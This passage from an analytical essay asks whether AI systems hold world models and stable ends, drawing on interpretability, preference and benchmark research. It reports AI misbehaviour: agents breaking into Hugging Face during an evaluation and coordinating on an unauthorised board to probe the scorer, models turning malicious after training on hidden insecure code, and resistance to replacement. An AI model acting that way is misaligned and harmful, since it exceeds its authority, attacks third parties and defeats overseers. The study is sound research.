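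An imperfect robot may switch buttons at slightly the wrong point. But with a failure rate of 0.1, it can choose the worse button only when that button has at least a 47% chance of success, so any such mistake is small.

For one-step goals, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method would do better. Suppose a robot's only task is to call a lift with a single press, and one button works 90% of the time and the other 60%. The robot presses the first button, as it would if the buttons worked 50% and 10% of the time, so its choice shows which button is better but not how good either one is. A system that pursues only immediate results can therefore perform perfectly without a world model.

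They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the chances with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal depth. This suggests the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, although the test environment was very small.

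The theorem's other assumptions are more restrictive. The system must see the complete state of its environment, the environment's probabilities must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The last assumption fails for a coding agent that can permanently delete a file, because nothing it does later will bring the file back.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved earlier that systems that adapt to changes in their surroundings, and not only to new goals, must have a causal model, which takes more knowledge. A robot may know that a warning light and a jammed door always go together without knowing which causes the other. It can pursue any goal in the building as it is, but if someone unplugs the light, it won't know whether the door will still jam.

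### When the agent cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem doesn't strictly apply to language-model agents, because they usually generate text with some randomness and have access to only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems with both features.

The new formula works only if the failure rate is below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the floor from its choices. With a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 attempts on the icy floor, the formula's estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. Cifuentes also shows that a world model can be recovered from much simpler goals, each offering only two alternatives, if the system chooses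 its actions without randomness.

The result holds even for a robot that can see nothing, because the goals concern what is true, whether or not the robot can observe it. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the right square, and the theorem sets no time limit, so the robot needs knowledge only to choose the right button at the start. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

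The proof also fails if the goals concern only what the robot observes. Suppose a cleaning robot has a broken sensor that always reports a clean floor. The robot needs some information about dirt and mops if its goal is a clean floor, but it needs none if its goal is a report of a clean floor, because the sensor already gives that report. This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about trained systems, because developers often have to reward results they can measure. A coding agent that learned only to make tests pass might have a lot of information about the tests and much less about whether the program works.

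### Information and its use

The theorems show that a successful system contains information in much the same sense as a complete railway timetable does. Someone could use the timetable to work out roughly how far apart two towns are, but the timetable doesn't calculate anything. The experimenter extracts the world model by asking for the system's choices, so a large enough table of choices would pass the same test. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the system uses it for planning.

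By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals with two alternatives grows so fast that the small world of 20 states and 5 actions would have about 10^120 of them at depth 2. No machine could store a table with an answer to each. But the experimenter needs answers to only a small fraction of these goals to extract the model, so a table could pass if its maker knew which ones the experimenter would ask about. A system that also succeeds at goals nobody could have foreseen must hold its information in a more compact form.

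Even then, the system might use compact information either to look ahead and compare results or to apply many rules of thumb that usually give the same answer. Researchers have to look inside the system to find out which it does.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce one token at a time, but researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a clear case of one looking further ahead than the next word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret. They then traced how "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, influenced one another and the output.

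Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". They tried inserting a feature for a planned word in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word in about 70% of cases.

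This is good evidence against premise 2 as a general claim about trained networks. The model selected an outcome several words ahead, then selected earlier words that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the outcome, the earlier words changed too, so the feature representing the outcome affected which words the model produced.

The same study found intermediate steps in how the model answers factual questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento.

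Planning the end of a line is much simpler than planning a week's work. The researchers also said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we shouldn't assume that the model plans in cases where we can't see what it is doing.

### Bundles of heuristics

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features computed the approximate size of the answer and another computed its last digit, 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its explanation seems to have come from what people write about addition, not from the computation it had just done.

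In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something similar in other language models. They identified the neurons that mattered most for simple sums and looked at when each became active. One kind of neuron responded when a number in the sum fell within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted. Many neurons following simple rules like this together usually picked out the right answer, though none calculated the sum alone. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method for arithmetic or memorised answers.

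Heuristics work well until something unusual happens. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks learned to give legal turns almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that these turns implied, it contained nonexistent streets that would have to pass over other streets. When they forced one network off its chosen route at about one turn in a hundred, the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

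This fits the result about one-step goals. A network can choose the next turn almost perfectly and still have a poor map, and the poor map matters only when a detour forces it to find a new route. Networks trained on random journeys, which covered a wider variety of streets, had better maps than those trained on efficient journeys.

These studies are old by the field's standards and used small networks or narrow tasks, so they don't show how often current models rely on heuristics. They do show that a network can answer ordinary cases well while having a poor model of what lies behind them. Kelly describes a related weakness in *Beyond Pattern Matching*: training compresses a huge amount of text into the network and preserves its statistical structure, but not the links between particular claims and their evidence. A coding agent might therefore expect a command to archive a file because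 most manuals say so, even though this project's manual says the command deletes it.

A commenter on the forum post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* argues that crude mechanisms can combine into reasoning very different in kind from any of them. This seems right. A chess player, for example, may use a first impression that a move looks dangerous to decide which lines to calculate. The question for premise 2 is whether the heuristics together make the choice depend on what would follow from it, and the rhyming model shows that they sometimes can.

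### A workspace inside the network

People can keep a thought in mind and use it for whatever comes next, which helps them combine separate pieces of knowledge. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, explains this ability by supposing that the brain has many specialised processes working mostly in isolation, and a shared workspace that many of them can read. Only a small part of the brain's activity gets into the workspace at any moment.

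Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar has emerged in Anthropic's models. They used a technique they call the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model was ready to put into words. At each layer of the network, they measured how a small change in activity would affect the chance of producing each token, then or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The averaging is meant to separate what a model is generally ready to talk about from what it happens to say in one context. For a new prompt, the lens gives a short list of words at each point in the processing.

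When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other cases the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or possible hidden instructions in a search result. The words became meaningful only after roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they were replaced by the words the model was about to output.

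A list of words could be a by-product of the processing, so the experiments that changed the workspace matter more. When researchers suppressed the workspace's contents, a model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from the workspace largely undid the improvement. So the model seems to use at least some of the same representations for what it might say and for what it does.

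Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything the theory describes in the brain. The brain passes signals around in loops, while the sharing they found happens in a single pass from the first layer to the last. They found no obviously separate processes competing for access, and the lens normally detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the study changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model and says that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

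The study is some evidence against the strong form of premise 3, that nothing inside a computer brings its steps together. A workspace lets one conclusion influence many later steps. But a model could have a good workspace and still lack a consistent way of settling which of its aims comes first when they conflict.

### Unfamiliar games

A system that had only a stock of familiar cases should do badly at games it had never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a test released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

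The best AI systems could hardly play them at first. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a top score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By July, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model had scored 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same day, which the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

| Software around the model | Score |
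|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for models from every company | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

A harness is another name for the runtime, which here shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models. The 99.9% figure comes from the same model, so the gap reflects how much depends on what the software keeps showing the model during a game, not improvement over time. The lower figure is the fairer measure of how well the model plays, but the higher one is just as relevant to what the model and software can do together, because people will mostly use them together.

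Both scores are hard to reconcile with a simple version of premise 2. The foundation keeps the games used for these scores private, so a developer can't fill a table with the right moves. A player also has to try an action, see what changes and use the result to choose later moves, which makes the games much closer to the changed-rule test than a question with a fixed answer is. Because winning takes many steps, the theorems suggest that a consistently successful player holds fairly accurate information about how the games work, although the test doesn't meet all of the theorems' assumptions.

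A defender of the lookup-table theory could answer that the training data probably included many similar invented games. That might be true, but the new games have different rules, so the system could carry over only a general method for exploring, something like "try each action once and see what moves". If such a method counts as a stored case, the theory no longer implies that the system works nothing out. For a fair test, the theory's defenders would have to say beforehand which games are too unfamiliar for the system to play.

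The scores don't show how the system finds its moves. It could search ahead or apply exploration heuristics that work on nearly any small game, and it may well do both. We also can't infer that it would do as well in a hospital or a company, where the effects of an action may take months to appear and it can't start over after a mistake.

We would also learn little about the system's goals from a perfect score. Unlike the noughts-and-crosses program, the system has to discover what counts as winning, but the game's designers chose that condition, and someone asked the system to play. We would learn more by seeing what it did when winning conflicted with another instruction, or when it could raise its score without playing the game.

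## Whether present AI systems have stable ends

A system that works out how to win an unfamiliar game is pursuing an end for as long as the game lasts. Its ends are stable only if it would pursue the same ones when someone reworded the request, opened a new session or gave it a much longer task. People don't meet this standard perfectly, since they buy different things when they are hungry than when they are well fed. But we can usually say what a friend wants and still be right a week later.

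### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes were short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the model had to answer A or B. The researchers used 500 outcomes and 23 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o. They usually asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, to measure how often the model chose each outcome.

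They then tried to explain all the proportions with one utility function. Because a model's answers vary, each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance that the model chooses x over y should then be:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ comes from the bell curve and turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a model chooses a bicycle over a parrot 84% of the time, the bicycle must score 1 more than the parrot. If it also chooses a holiday over the bicycle 84% of the time, the holiday must score 2 more than the parrot. The formula predicts that the model will choose the holiday over the parrot about 98% of the time. If the model's answers were unrelated to one another, they would often differ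 from such predictions.

Mazeika and colleagues' utility function uses only 1,000 numbers to cover 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, and they tested it on choices they hadn't used to fit it. It is therefore different from a trivial utility function, which merely lists whatever a system did.

The fit improved steadily as models got larger. The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. In larger models, a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity predicted the utilities nearly as well as fitting them to the choices did. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

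The researchers also looked for signs that models value some things as means. They described 20 situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. Larger models' scores tended to match those of someone who valued the starting points for their results. The match was much weaker when the researchers put unrealistic probabilities into the analysis, such as hard work reducing the chance of a promotion.

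These results count against the view that a model's answers are a jumble of fragments from its training text, but a sceptic can accept that the answers are orderly and still doubt that the model has ends. Larger models from different companies also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the companies train on much of the same text. A model could learn from that text which outcomes people think better, just as it learns which mountains are higher, and could then rank the outcomes consistently without wanting any of them.

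### When the wording or the order changes

In the result that got the most attention, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

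Both results could be accurate. A manager may say that two applicants are equally good and still pick the man whenever she has to choose. She has a bias that her company should know about, but it doesn't follow that she wants more men in the office or would act to bring that about. Forced choices are a good way to find a bias like hers, but we can learn little from them about what someone is trying to achieve.

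Khan and colleagues also put questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for the words of an answer instead of its number, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between two countries' populations.

Researchers trained models on collections of opinions and measured how much the models' own answers changed. In most cases, listing the answer options in reverse order reversed the direction of the measured change, so the same training could seem to make a model agree more or agree less.

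Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, replaced A and B with other labels, and put the questions after long stretches of unrelated software text. The rankings stayed much the same each time.

The order of the options did sometimes affect the model's choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed first, as option A. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. They conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say so. Any inconsistency could be explained away as indifference, but this explanation can be tested. If it is right, a big enough change in the sum should end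 the effect, and it did.

Models' preferences are probably fairly stable when the differences between options are large and unstable when they are small. Similarly, most people would reliably take a car over $1,000, but how strongly they agree with a statement about tradition may well depend on the layout of the form.

Numerical answers are less consistent still. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, they should be willing to pay $20 to swap the lamp for the chair. The models' estimates broke rules like this often enough that no single utility function could accurately summarise them. The models were guessing somebody else's preferences, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model has preferences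 of its own. The inconsistency matters more for an agent that shops for someone, because the agent may buy different things depending on how it words the question to itself.

### Whether preferred outcomes make a model try harder

If a model has ends, they should affect what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, do better work for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the pairwise choices, this time about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so the stated preferences were again very consistent.

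They then asked the models to write essays, summarize grant proposals, report on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the piece won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. This outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome had been promised for either.

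The researchers also made other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the piece written under the first condition |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
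| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. A bigger gap between the two outcomes made no difference. The models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake, and letting them reason before writing an essay didn't help.

As in the mouse experiment, Zhou and Ackerman changed the results that good work would produce, but the work stayed the same. This result is strong evidence that a consistent ranking need not be a set of ends.

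The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse for harmful causes, so they weren't simply ignoring that part of the prompt. A stronger defence of stable ends is that a model's main end is to do what the request asks, just as a good translator aims to do the job well even for a client whose politics she dislikes. That would explain why an appeal for effort improved the models' work and a donation to pandas didn't. This explanation resembles Frankish's suggestion that a chatbot wants only to play the chat game, but nobody used it to predict the results in advance.

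The experiment also measured only how well the models did a task they had already been given. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. Preferences may therefore affect what a model agrees to do more than how well it does it. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models.

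### Why erratic failure does not show that ends are absent

A system that pursued the wrong end would tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by behaving erratically. They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

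error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Each program that an agent wrote for a coding task went through a set of tests. We can count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so the right result is always 1. Suppose an agent attempts the same repair ten times, and we look at its results on one of the tests.

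| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

With five passes, the average result is 0.5, so the bias is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. Every result is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.25.

With nine passes and one failure, the agent succeeds nearly every time but has the highest error-incoherence of the three, because the measure describes only errors and the one failure differs from what the agent usually does. An archer whose arrows land all around the bull's-eye would also score close to 1, and we can tell what she is aiming at from where the arrows land.

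Consistent failure doesn't prove that a system has an end, either. Under the changed rule, the noughts-and-crosses table would lose with an error-incoherence of 0, but it wouldn't be trying to lose.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of the reason is that harder tasks take longer. But when the researchers split the attempts at each task into a shorter half and a longer half, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about as accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherent errors, since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already become incoherent.

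Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind, but scale had a mixed effect on how consistent the remaining errors were. Compared with the errors of smaller models, they were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

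Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a sceptic could say that the longer these systems run, the less they behave like agents. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones can work for far longer, so the study's figures may be out of date even if the pattern holds.

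Consistent misbehaviour should also be less common in this study than elsewhere, because each task had a known right answer and the researchers think the models' training hadn't rewarded anything very different from it. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because better training would remove other kinds of error.

Variance also builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. In an experiment that averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent that checks its work may get some of the same benefit. But actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged, so an agent acting in the world has to catch many of its mistakes before it acts.

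### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), offers a theory of where a model's apparent ends come from. Predicting a story requires keeping track of what its characters want. If Linda asks David for a reference, and David secretly wants the same job, a network that ignored his ambition would predict the next paragraph badly. They argue that the first stage of training therefore teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, which is mainly what chatbot users interact with.

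When researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. The difference would be hard to explain if a model learned only which outputs go with which inputs, but it makes sense if training changes the model's character, because someone who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request may just be helpful.

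Researchers also found that the feature inside GPT-4o that most strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Models sometimes talk as a human character would. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

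A sceptic may call all this pattern matching, since the network continues a text the way such texts usually go. But if the text is about someone with aims, continuing it well can require working out what would achieve them. The sceptic might also say that a fictional character such as Hamlet doesn't really want anything. The Assistant differs from Hamlet in that its lines include commands that other software carries out.

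If the theory is right, a model's ends are only as stable as the network's portrayal of the character, and that portrayal sometimes fails. Some assistants, when asked to repeat one word many times, eventually produced text that resembled their training data. Emotional conversations could move models away from the internal activity associated with the Assistant. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues guess that the network was failing to combine contradictory ideas about the character.

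### Whether the network has ends beyond the character's

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in such a system. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about what one prefers. They describe several possibilities, including these:

- The network has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. People picture this as a monster, a "shoggoth", wearing a mask.
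- The network has no aims, and runs the character as an operating system runs a program.
- The network contains a simple "router" that switches between characters, and the switching serves an end that none of the characters has.

One example of a router involves two characters, Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and Bob, who knows it only up to 2020. Suppose developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know what happened, so neither character is lying, but the system still misleads the user.

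One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the model. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for harming a city's population. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it tended to predict whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the same network before its later training usually gave the two results about even odds.

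The model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's, and a fair coin should come up heads half the time. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences. Alternatively, the character's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict texts in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

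In a person, we would call this wishful thinking, and it would not affect how the coin lands. But when a language model runs as an agent, its predictions are also its actions, so a tendency to predict what it prefers would also be a tendency to bring it about, whichever explanation is correct.

The researchers give two reasons to expect that most of a model's agency belongs to the character. Later training may mostly draw out abilities that the network already has, and adapting a character it can already simulate is an easy way to fit that training. But networks that learn chess from scratch try to win without simulating anyone, so ends don't require a character. Much more training of that kind, especially on tasks unlike anything people do, might produce ends that no character has. The researchers hadn't noticed their theory getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers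 greatly increased the later training, but they don't rule out that this will happen.

### What a model takes itself to be

Many people worry that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. The consequences would depend on what a system identifies with, which could be the trained network, the character, a single session or a whole family of models. If a model identifies with its network, learning that its developers will replace the network is like learning that it will die, whereas for a model that identifies with the family, it is more like growing older. In 2026, researchers found that telling a model to adopt a different identity of this kind can change its behavior as much as giving it a different goal.

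A sceptic can fairly say that if a sentence about identity changes what a system does this much, its ends aren't very stable. A defender might answer that the end stays the same and only its object changes. For example, two bakers may each want their shop's owner to do well, but one who thinks of the shop as his own may fight to keep it, while one who thinks of it as his family's may be glad to hand it to his daughter.

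If a model that identifies with its family of models accepts being replaced, threatening the whole family could help researchers test whether it still wishes to survive. If it objects, the wish was there all along. If it accepts that too, the new identity probably removed the wish, or the wish was never strong. Some of the most dramatic cases of models acting with apparent hostility began when they learned that a successor would replace their network, so those results may depend partly on which identity the model had assumed.

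### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of this evidence comes from asking models questions or setting them short tasks. A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their computer security skills. Nobody had asked them to do this. In August, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published a brief independent investigation. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

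METR judged that the agent's main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Understanding the scorer sounds like an end, or at least a means to one. Developers train agents to get high scores, and an agent that knows how the scoring works can get a higher score.

Pattern matching explains part of this quite well. The agents were in a security test, and people have written a great deal about break-ins, so an attack of some kind was a likely continuation. It is less obvious why so many agents took an interest in the scorer, but once a few had posted messages about it, others may have continued the pattern. If the agents ran on similar networks, they would also tend to respond to similar messages in similar ways. The agreement of 700 agents is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared aim than the agreement of 700 people would be.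 Agents' statements about their motives also call for some caution, since Claude gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59.

The best way to prevent another attack depends on which explanation is right. If the agents were after information about the scorer, blocking one route to it may only lead them to look for another. If they attacked only because the setting resembled stories about hacking, changing the setting might be enough.

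Researchers could tell these apart by repeating the evaluation in a sealed simulation and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Agents that want a high score | Agents that want to understand the scorer | Agents that continue a familiar kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the scorer fully at the start | Mostly stop attacking | Mostly stop attacking | Attack about as often |
| Fix every agent's score in advance | Mostly stop attacking | Attack about as often | Attack about as often |
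| Put the explanation in a file they may open | Read the file | Read the file | Attack about as often |

An explanation of the scorer also changes the text that the agents are continuing, so a sceptic could say that a drop in attacks is no evidence about their ends. To answer this, the researchers could give another group an equally long explanation of an unrelated scorer. If only the relevant explanation stopped the attacks, the agents would have been responding to what they still needed to find out. The explanation would also work only if the agents believed it, and agents in a test may have good reason to doubt what they are told.

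I would expect the result to lie somewhere between the columns, with some agents pursuing the information and others copying them.

 

About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join in, so whatever the attackers were after didn't guide all of them. Even clear evidence that the agents had ends would cover only one evaluation, and an interest in the scorer might last only as long as there was a score to improve. To find out, researchers could give the same agents an unrelated, unscored job the following week, such as tidying a database, leave a description of another scorer within reach, and see whether any of them opened it.
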